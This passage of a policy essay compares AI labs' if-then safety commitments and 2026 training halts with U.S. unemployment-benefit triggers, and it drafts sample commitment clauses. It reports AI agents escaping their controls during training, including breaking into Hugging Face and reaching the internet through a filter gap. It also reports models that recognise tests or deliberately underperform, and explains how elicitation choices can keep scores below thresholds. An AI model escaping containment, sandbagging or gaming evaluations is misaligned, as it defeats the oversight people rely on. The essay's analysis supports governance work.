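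| Halt | What prompted it | Did a written threshold require it? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Partly, for Astra | Two weeks for some training; longer for its largest planned run |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | An AI agent reached the internet during training | No | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | Managers' judgment that safeguards were not yet good enough | No | At least six weeks |

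OpenAI's August slowdown had two causes, only one of which was a threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that AI agents in OpenAI's tests had escaped their controls at least three times over three weeks, once breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could safely restart.

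No capability threshold required this. The framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. In August OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that one model, Astra, might have reached that level, and it discusses Astra separately from the break-in. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A safeguard that depends on an estimate of capability fails when the estimate is too low, and OpenAI learned that its estimate was too low only through the break-in.

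The Astra pause is the closest example so far of a costly if-then commitment that held. OpenAI had a written rule, found evidence that the rule might apply, and paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new security standard. It acted on a suspicion, although the rule is written for a model that "reaches" the threshold. A significant share of that work was still paused on August 18. The Next Web, citing Axios, reports that this may have been the first time a leading developer slowed one of its own models because of cyber risk.

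The two-week pause was broader, covering reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. During those weeks the company strengthened its research systems, tested them by attacking them, and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it looked for evidence from smaller runs that its models would behave well. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources toward safety.

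*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the improvements weren't enough. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter for internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then "decided to pause" all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026).

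Managers chose this second pause, but they had a written reason for it. OpenAI's safety argument for the run assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. When the first assumption turned out to be false, the argument no longer justified going ahead. OpenAI also said it would end the pause once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. That is more precise than the restart condition it gave in August, which was about meeting its standards and gathering evidence.

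EB has a related fault in that it switches off when its indicator improves, even if the problem remains. In August, OpenAI let some training resume after fixing the weaknesses it knew about, and a different one appeared a month later. This suggests that ending a halt needs as much scrutiny as starting one. It doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too soon, since no amount of testing finds every gap.

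Anthropic's delay had the least to do with a rule. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced it on November 30 and called it proactive rather than a response to an incident. Nolan writes that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the model's release and limits on employees' use of it. The difference matters because delaying release alone doesn't prevent theft or stop a model from misbehaving inside the company.

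Anthropic's policy didn't require any of this. Its promise to delay applies only to models past the research threshold, and only in the two situations involving rivals. Since April the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause in other circumstances too, and it did so here. The company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but neither Nolan nor Johnson reports any test for whether that progress is enough.

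### What the halts cost

Neither company seems to have put a figure on the cost. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and later that its pause of training and testing had a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. Johnson reports that Amodei also wrote of "costly delays", including to some earlier launches that Anthropic had held back because its misuse filters weren't good enough. Anthropic has also been moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after already moving dozens.

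Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence, and weekend-long rumors that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have contributed to the rise. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that any voluntary delay would be a disaster for the company that announced it.

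In February, Karnofsky had written that he didn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The halts don't strictly refute him, because they were short and, apart from the halt to work on Astra, didn't follow from such a policy. A company that accepts a six-week pause may well refuse the kind he feared, which could have lasted for years. But the halts do weaken his more general point that a company would achieve little by stopping alone, because OpenAI used its pauses to close real gaps in its security.

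Amodei's position has changed less than the delay suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the field needs to slow down, but he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. As in version 3.0 of its policy, the company asks more of the industry than it will do alone.

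### When governments change the rules

The clearest government override came on January 20, 2025, when President Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California's law later used, and to share their safety test results. The requirement lasted less than 15 months. Trump could repeal it with a signature, whereas changing the Extended Benefits (EB) program takes an act of Congress.

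The European Union has acted more gradually. Its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The reason was fair, since companies can't easily follow standards that don't exist. Without the final deadlines, slow work on the standards could have postponed the rules indefinitely. The Commission still began enforcing frontier developers' duties on schedule.

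In the United States, the larger fight has been over state laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California's SB 53 still took effect three weeks later.

The federal government has also intervened in the other direction. In mid-2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited undefined national security concerns. The order was stricter than anything in Anthropic's policy, but it wasn't a trigger, because outsiders couldn't know which capability would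 prompt it or what would end it.

### Which way do overrides go?

When Congress has overridden EB, it has mostly done so to pay more, and it had good political reasons. Someone who loses 13 weeks of benefits at the average rate loses about $6,400 and knows that Congress could restore it. In a bad recession, every state has voters in that position. Taxpayers share the cost of helping them, and few notice their part of it. This explanation fits most of the record, though Congress cut the program in 1981 and let emergency benefits end abruptly in 2013.

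An AI trigger distributes gains and losses the other way round. Suppose a halt would cost five companies $1 billion each but reduce the risk of a disaster enough to be worth an average of $50 to each of 300 million people. The halt would produce $15 billion in benefits at a cost of $5 billion. But each company would have $1 billion at stake, while few people would lobby over $50, and nobody would ever find out whether the halt had saved them. If political pressure determines when safeguards are overridden, we should expect AI safeguards to be removed even when their benefits exceed their costs.

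Much of the record fits this argument. Anthropic dropped its general pause, both companies made allowances for less careful rivals, and the president repealed the reporting rule. The argument also explains why a company's own promise is especially easy to break. Unemployed people have representatives in Congress when it votes on benefits, but most of the people Anthropic's policy protects have no say in who sits on its board.

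The halts of 2026 are evidence to the contrary. One likely reason for them is that the escapes had identifiable victims, including OpenAI. A model that breaks out of its controls can damage its maker's own systems, so OpenAI was protecting itself as well as the public. A company has less need to protect itself when the danger is that a customer will make a weapon and use it on strangers. Voluntary halts are therefore more likely when a model escapes than when it helps someone make a weapon.

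The public has also become less passive than the argument assumes. Johnson writes that a backlash against AI partly defined the midterm elections of November 2026, and that the Democratic leader in the House had promised to make AI regulation a top priority. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. If enough voters care, politicians may override AI rules in favor of safety, much as they did with unemployment benefits.

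Like Congress when it passed emergency extensions, the people who ordered the halts did more than the rule required because the rule plainly wasn't enough. Such decisions can be sensible, but nobody can count on them beforehand, and the people who make them can end them at any time. They also tend to come after the harm is visible. Congress suspended the lookback after states with high unemployment began to lose benefits, and OpenAI extended its monitoring after a model broke into another company.

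Revising a rule is not necessarily a bad sign. Karnofsky asks people to judge each change on its merits, and failing to revise a rule can leave its faults in place, as with EB, where Congress has kept a formula with known faults in the law for decades. A better test is whether the revised rule still protects the people it was meant to protect. The 1972 suspension of the lookback passes this test because it restored benefits to people in places where jobs were scarce. Anthropic's 2024 decision to require evidence that a model was safe also passes.

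Version 3.0 passes only in part. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and told the public more, but for the worst dangers it removed the promised consequence without replacing it with a smaller one. The impossible requirement was a real fault, but Anthropic could have corrected it by promising to hold a model back until the company met a standard within its reach.

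## Who can tilt a trigger in their own favor?

Gaming a trigger means arranging its rule, measurement or timing to get the result one wants. With Extended Benefits (EB), states have done this mostly through the rule, by choosing which optional triggers to adopt. Their choice has usually depended on whether the federal government was paying. Once they had chosen, they applied the formulas almost exactly. An AI developer has more ways to game a trigger, because it writes the rule, runs the tests, picks the date and words the conclusion. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors check some of this from inside the companies, but the companies still control much of the evidence that the public sees.

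### States choose their rule

Acosta and colleagues examined all 202 changes that states made to their optional triggers between 1981 and 2022 and classified each by its main motive. About 85 percent followed a change in federal funding. States adopted the option based on the total unemployment rate (TUR) when the federal government paid the whole cost of EB, and dropped it when they again had to pay half.

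Some legislatures made this automatic, with clauses that keep the option in force only while the federal government provides full funding. Clauses that covered any full federal funding restored the option during the pandemic, but states whose clauses named one particular act of Congress needed a new law to restore it.

When full funding ended in September 2021, New Jersey could go on paying more than 100,000 long-term unemployed people because it had adopted the TUR option permanently. Its unemployment rate was 7.2 percent. Neighboring New York had a higher rate, 7.7 percent, but it also had a funding clause, and more than 650,000 people there lost their benefits (Raderman 2022, *Federal UI Hid the Shortcomings of State Extended Benefits*). Only twelve states had the option permanently. New York had never promised to pay half, but its clause made help for the unemployed depend on who was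 paying rather than on how scarce jobs were.

A few states changed their rule when they could already see what the change would do. West Virginia adopted the option based on the insured unemployment rate in April 1982 and could start paying Extended Benefits (EB) at once, whereas other states responding to the 1981 act waited until October. Acosta and colleagues think a local downturn may explain the timing. In 1994 Maine adopted the option based on the total unemployment rate for six weeks. Federal emergency benefits were about to expire, and the state wanted its residents to qualify for EB instead.

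Colorado did something similar in the pandemic. Its EB switched off in November 2020 because of a low IUR, and the state then added the TUR option, according to the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank. Once EB switches off, it must normally stay off for 13 weeks, even if the state adds this option. Congress waived the wait that December and let states count the new option from November 1, so they could choose a rule after seeing the figures it would apply to. Colorado's change is easy to defend, since the IUR was leaving out people on extensions, but a rule doesn't bind anyone if it can be chosen after the result is known.

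Other states declined the TUR option even when the federal government offered to cover the full cost. Twelve states did without it in 2012, and in all of them except Iowa and Hawaii, Barack Obama's share of the 2008 vote had been below the median. Arkansas, one of the twelve, paid EB from April to September 2009 but could have paid it until May 2012. According to Acosta and colleagues, the most likely explanation is that states disagree about whether longer benefits hurt the economy. Washington State switched its IUR option several times in the early 1980s as control of its legislature passed between the parties.

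States have tilted the trigger in both directions, more because of money than ideology. The closest parallel in AI is a developer that keeps a promise only while its rivals keep theirs, since that promise also depends on others sharing the burden.

### They follow it once chosen

The calculator that Acosta and colleagues built covers the emergency extensions as well as EB. It reproduces whether benefits were on or off in 99.87 percent of 164,016 state-weeks. Of the 218 mismatches, 112 come from the emergency program of the 1970s, and the typical mismatch lasted two weeks.

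So states rarely departed from the formula. But the match is not evidence that the unemployment figures were accurate, because the calculator takes them as given. A state that reported a false rate and then applied the formula correctly would still match perfectly.

A state can also lower its IUR without falsifying anything. The IUR counts only people on regular benefits, and Raderman notes that short benefit periods and low take-up make it understate unemployment. Suppose 6 percent of a state's covered workers are claiming regular benefits, a third of them for more than 12 weeks. If the state cuts those benefits from 26 weeks to 12, its IUR falls to about 4 percent, below the mandatory threshold, even if none of the claimants has found a job. States that shortened their benefits may well have had other reasons, but the cut also makes EB harder to trigger.

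### Why the measurer's independence matters

The TUR comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a federal agency that doesn't pay for EB and whose methods are public. The bureau's independence came under pressure on August 1, 2025, when President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that its jobs figures had been rigged. Hours earlier, the bureau had reported that employers added only 73,000 jobs in July and had lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, a Heritage Foundation economist who had criticized the bureau, but withdrew the nomination at the end of September. In January 2026 he chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau's own staff.

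The disputed numbers were job counts from a survey of employers, not unemployment rates. Large revisions to these counts are normal because many employers answer the survey late. The commissioner doesn't calculate the figures. Nothing suggests that the dismissal changed any state's unemployment rate.

Near a threshold, even a small error can determine whether EB turns on. Michigan's rate in early 2021 was a tenth of a point too low for the TUR option. In a state with 5 million people in the labor force, a tenth of a point is 5,000 people. An official who feared for their job could keep EB off by settling a few doubtful choices of method in whichever way lowers the rate. Published procedures and a fixed schedule help protect the figures, because outsiders have a good chance of noticing if staff depart from them. Changing those procedures unnoticed would take much longer than replacing the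 commissioner, which the president can do in a day.

### What an AI developer can choose

AI developers have no statistical bureau. The company that would bear the cost of a halt usually measures the capability that would cause one.

An AI developer can choose who tests its model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. No rule required it to. A state can't keep out the household survey used to measure its unemployment.

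Whoever tests a model can also decide how hard to try to draw out its full abilities, which evaluators call elicitation. This can change a score more than a new model does. Suppose a model finds a working way into a computer system in 5 percent of its attempts. It then has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 92 percent chance in fifty. An attacker can make fifty attempts, since it is obvious when one has worked. If the threshold is a 50 percent chance of success, the tester can keep the model below it by allowing ten attempts instead of fifty.

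Too little testing time, like too little effort, can make a model look less capable than it is. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in 2025. METR expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores. A company in a hurry to release a model will tend to underestimate it, even without intending to, and a low estimate allows the release to go ahead.

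The date of a test determines which version of the model it covers. If a developer tests an early version and then keeps training, the score describes only the early version.

Finally, the developer chooses how to word the verdict on whether it has crossed a threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Doubling the pace of progress is one of the two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested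 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

An unemployment rate of 6.4 percent is an official number, and nobody has to interpret it to see that it is below 6.5. The speedup of 1.97 is a rough estimate, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the speedup is really below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

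In Anthropic's favor, METR could write this only because the company had shown it the private version. But the disagreement had no automatic effect, because the research threshold counts as crossed only when Anthropic determines that it has been. The disagreement also came late, since METR published on November 5, nearly four months after the date the report describes.

### When the model can recognize the test

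A person who answers the household survey has nothing to gain from distorting the answer, because one reply hardly changes a state's unemployment rate. AI tests are different because a model can react to being tested. Models can often recognize a test from artificial details in the task or from its resemblance to other tests.

Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI, cited in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), showed that models behave differently when they detect evaluation or oversight. It also found that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favor what the grader seems to want over a user's instructions. Good behavior in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere. METR has worried that models' awareness of being tested weakens Anthropic's assessments of its Claude Opus models, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude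 Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

Awareness of being tested is mainly a problem for tests of how a model behaves, but a capability test fails if the model deliberately underperforms. In 2024 Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test along with documents indicating that a high score would lead the developers to remove some of their abilities. Some of the models then gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. The experiment was artificial, and it doesn't show that models do this in real capability tests. But the documents described a trigger, a score above which the developers would act, and some models scored lower because of it.

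This makes an outsider's job harder, because even an honest rerun of the developer's test may produce the same misleading score. Assessors need other evidence, such as the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, its training records, and its behavior in ordinary internal use. Outsiders who test a finished model shortly before release usually get none of these. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

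### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access so they could verify its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

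By then METR had spent two months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took eleven weeks, required the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. These estimates are close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but they don't show whether it has been crossed, because Anthropic measures from its fastest earlier pace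 and METR's baseline includes a fairly slow stretch.

METR could check Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, its training figures, and the date each model reached most employees. Those dates would let an assessor notice a model that was in heavy use before anyone had tested it properly. METR couldn't be sure it had seen everything relevant, since Anthropic could decline individual requests. It also relied on records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

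The public can verify much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to reveal the redactions and describe what was missing, and it published its overall conclusions freely. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Even a safety advocate might accept this serious reason, but it applies most strongly to the most alarming evidence.

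Redactions mattered less in earlier reports. In 2025 METR judged that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage risk were justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the exceptions it noted, none of the four companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. Redactions may matter more now because evidence about faster research also shows how to do research faster.

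### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly pledged employee-like access on September 12. The program that OpenAI described on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The terms below come from Transluce, Apollo Research and Mowshowitz (2026), whose *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's descriptions.

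| Assessor | What it can check | What it can't check or show |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models work against their developers' control in training, tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run; later, probably, its monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
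| Transluce (six weeks) | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Sees only selected tests and a handful of models; can't publish results on models in internal use only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research and Transluce to remove confidential information, and both can explain how the redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to cut something merely because it is unfavorable. Transluce will also disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. It will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee can learn about a problem in an unreleased model even when the public can't.

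Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would deter the employee with the most to report. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

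A larger gap is that none of the published assignments includes checking whether a model has reached the High or Critical capability threshold, the trigger that OpenAI's release rule depends on. All four assessments are about how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them. METR's work at Anthropic came closer to checking a trigger, because it examined the speedup that the research threshold is about.

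### Who checks the assessors?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few people, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

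The charge of closeness is fair, but METR's conduct counts against the conclusion Gyges draws from it. METR found Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate in one review and questioned the company's judgment about the threshold in the next. The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, because their role is set by law, but Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors and could decline to invite them again.

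A legislature might do better, but the first attempt has made little progress. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish operations, refused on December 4. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity justifies withholding the evidence from the public but not from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by December 11.

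Acosta and colleagues needed no such permission because they reconstructed nearly half a century of decisions about unemployment benefits from notices the Department of Labor published every week. When a notice was wrong, they could usually tell from a later one.

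## How should a conditional commitment be written, given this record?

A good conditional commitment has a fixed threshold, a measurer the developer doesn't control, and safeguards that work before anyone needs them. It applies until tests show the model is safe, instead of taking effect only after they show it is dangerous. Any such commitment will sometimes lead to the wrong result, so it should let the developer opt out, but with a penalty for doing so. The same advice applies to recent proposals for unemployment benefits that grow if AI destroys jobs. Those benefits are best tied to unemployment itself, whatever caused it.

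### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose a developer promises, "If the model is dangerous, we will pause." Nobody could show that the developer had broken this promise, because it leaves out what counts as dangerous, who decides, and how long the pause lasts. The version below covers only help with biological weapons, and the developer would need a similar one for each other danger. The numbers are illustrative. Some clauses rest on evidence, because they address problems that have already come up at an AI company, while others rest on analogy to problems that have so far come up only in unemployment insurance.

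> We will measure what share of people with a college education but no expertise can use the model's help to finish a harmless laboratory project that is as hard as making a known biological weapon. They will use a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and may try as often as they like.

The clause counts people who finish a project because an evaluator can measure that, unlike "dangerous". It specifies a model version that doesn't refuse requests, so that refusals can't lower the count and lead the developer to remove safeguards. Extended Benefits (EB) switched off in Minnesota this way, when people receiving the extra weeks of benefits dropped out of the count. No AI developer seems to have removed a safeguard through this mistake, so the requirement to test this version rests on analogy.

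> The threshold is one person in ten. It stays the same whatever earlier models, or our rivals' models, can do.

The figure is Karnofsky's. Before adopting it, the evaluator should run the project once with people who have no AI, because if one in eight of them finished, every model would cross the threshold. After that, the evaluator should keep the figure fixed. California lost Extended Benefits (EB) with unemployment at 10.9 percent because the program compared that rate with earlier years, when unemployment had also been high. This is also an analogy, but a strong one, since the arithmetic of a moving baseline is the same whatever is being measured.

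> If the trial cannot run or gives no usable result, outside specialists whom we name before training starts will estimate the share instead. They will clear the model only if each of them estimates the share to be below one in twenty.

When Anthropic's tests of research ability stopped giving usable results, it relied on a survey of 16 employees, which is direct evidence for naming a backup measure early. Specialists' estimates are less precise than a trial, so the clause requires a wider margin when they are used.

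> An evaluator we do not control will run the trial and publish whether the model has crossed the threshold. Its contract lasts three years, and we cannot end it early.

METR's doubts about Anthropic's research threshold had no effect because only Anthropic's verdict counts. That supports this clause, though it is only a single disagreement. A fixed contract stops a company from dismissing an evaluator over an unwelcome result. The evaluator may still hope for a renewal, so a public body with its own budget would be better.

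> We will treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold until the trial shows, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one person in ten succeeds. This also applies if the trial is late or its result is unclear.

If one person in ten could succeed, the chance that all 29 people in a trial would fail is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7 percent. A trial of 29 people therefore clears the model if none of them succeeds. A trial with one success would need 46 people to clear it. A trial with fewer than 29 people can't clear the model, so the developer gains nothing by running one.

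Federal law has no clear default for missing data, so when October 2025 had no unemployment rate, nobody could be sure how to calculate the average. Evidence from AI suggests a default can work. Anthropic tightened safeguards on Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did the same for Astra, because they couldn't rule out that the models were dangerous.

> While this applies, we will apply filters for weapons questions to everyone who uses the model and keep its weights under security that an outside auditor has confirmed. Both safeguards must work before training begins. If either fails, we will stop running the model until that safeguard works again. We will hold enough cash to go six months without the model's revenue.

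The clause now calls for a pause only after a less disruptive measure has failed. Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise after concluding that it might have to pause for years to build the security the promise required. The first part of this clause therefore rests on evidence. It should also make honest measurement easier, since evaluators will feel less pressure over a result that triggers a filter than over one that triggers a shutdown.

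The argument for the cash reserve is an analogy with the states, which mostly adopted easier EB triggers when the federal government was paying. A developer that hasn't set aside money for a halt will probably be just as reluctant to begin one. For a model that earns $500 million a month, the reserve would be $3 billion, or six months of earnings.

> A halt ends 30 days after the evaluator has tried and failed to breach the repaired system. Filters are removed only after the model has passed two trials at least three months apart.

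OpenAI restarted some training in August 2026 and stopped again in September, which is weak evidence that restarts should be slow. A better reason for a slow restart is that leaving a filter on too long does less harm than taking it off too early. But managers will hesitate to begin a halt that is slow to end, so the clause doesn't leave that decision to them.

> We may loosen these rules only if we publish the new text and our reasons 90 days in advance, and never for a model whose training has begun. We may tighten them at once.

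The evidence for this clause is that Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons about three months before reporting that its models might meet the old one. Under the clause, the old threshold would still have covered every model already in training. California's law lets a developer wait up to 30 days after making a change to explain it, which is too late for anyone to object before the change is made.

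The result is still only a promise. California's SB 53 requires the developer to publish a policy and follow it, so including the promise in that policy would make it partly enforceable, though the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

### When the written rule is wrong

The best argument against drafting these commitments in advance is that nobody can foresee the case that will matter. In the 2022 simulation, Congress's case-by-case decisions targeted benefits better than automatic rules would have. Discretion has done well in AI too, since most of the halts of 2026 happened without a capability threshold requiring them. A rule can also demand something impossible, as Anthropic's did.

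In those halts the companies did more than their rules required. The text above also allows this, because it sets only a minimum. It is harder to decide when a developer should be free to do less. Suppose criminals are using another company's model to break into hospitals, and this developer's model could find the flaws first, but its weapons filters have just failed and the rules require a halt. Without an exception, the developer might well break the rules anyway, and people would then have little reason to trust its other rules.

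An escape clause permits a departure at a price stated beforehand. For example:

> Two-thirds of our board may suspend these rules for up to 60 days. Within two days we will announce which rule we have suspended and why. We will give away everything we earn from the model during the suspension. We will not use this clause to publish the model's weights.

The fee for breaking a rule has to depend on what the developer stands to gain. A flat fee of $100 million would not prevent a departure that would bring in $300 million. A fee of $1 billion would, but it would not prevent one worth $2 billion. Making the developer give up all the revenue from the departure works at either scale, and people could more easily believe that the board had a reason other than money. OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals requires an announcement but no payment.

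But the developer still keeps the lead it gains by working while others wait. It can earn the money back after the 60 days, and a fee based on current revenue doesn't account for those later earnings. The fee also doesn't separate good reasons for departing from bad ones. Paying it shows only that the board badly wanted to depart, and a board convinced that it must beat a reckless rival may want this most when it is mistaken.

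A payment also can't undo a catastrophe, and the people at risk have no vote on whether to accept the payment. The clause therefore excludes publishing weights, the one step the developer could never reverse. Someone outside the company would also have to collect the money. I would be more confident in an escape clause if a legislature set the price, because the developer then couldn't lower it or neglect to pay.

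### Senator Wyden's bill

AI could also test the unemployment rules themselves by putting many people out of work. On October 23, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, released a draft law to prepare for this, according to the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits by 2028. The second part of the bill would make the federal government pay the whole cost of EB, change its triggers, add more weeks when unemployment is high, and provide a transition for people who still have weeks left when EB ends in their state.

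The first four headings in that part are identical to those of the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), an earlier Wyden proposal that the new bill "builds on and expands". The earlier bill's numbers, which come from Senator Bennet's office's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025), are therefore the best guide to how the new triggers would work.

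| Provision | EB now | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Total unemployment rate for 13 weeks | 6.5% in the state, with a lookback, if the state has adopted the option | 5.5% in the state or the nation, no lookback |
| Rise in national unemployment | No trigger | Sahm rule (a rise of half a point) |
| Insured unemployment rate | 5% with a lookback, or 6% without one as an option | 5%, no lookback |
| Does that rate include people on EB? | No | Yes |
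| Longer benefits | 20 weeks at 8% | 26 weeks at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5%, 52 at 8.5% |
| Who pays | Half federal, half state | Federal government |
| When EB switches off | Payments stop | Claimants keep their remaining weeks |
| Minimum time off | 13 weeks | None |

Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, also reports that the new bill would provide 52 weeks at 8.5 percent, compared with 26 weeks now. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* calls this a doubling. In the 2025 bill, however, the 52 weeks were added to regular benefits, for a total of 78.

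These triggers would fix most of the problems with the current ones. Californians in 2012 could have drawn up to 52 weeks of EB instead of losing it, and Michigan would have kept EB in 2021. Full federal funding would remove the states' main reason for declining an easier trigger. The 26-week minimum would stop a state from lowering its insured rate by shortening regular benefits.

The 2025 bill would only partly repair the insured rate, though. It would count people on EB, but the summary doesn't mention people on emergency extensions, who were also missing from the count in Minnesota. The summary also doesn't mention what to do when a month has no unemployment rate.

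A low, fixed threshold also raises the concern that led Congress to adopt the lookback. California and the District of Columbia were both above 5.5 percent in September 2025, when national unemployment was low, and could have qualified for EB if their rates had stayed that high for three months. The Sahm trigger would have started 13 extra weeks of benefits in every state during the false alarm of 2024. That mistake would have cost fairly little, since only people who had exhausted their regular benefits could have claimed the money.

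Blake said in October that the bill was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled the Finance Committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Thresholds for AI job loss

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for AI's effects on work. It describes three scenarios and proposes the unemployment rate as "the primary trigger" for the responses to each scenario.

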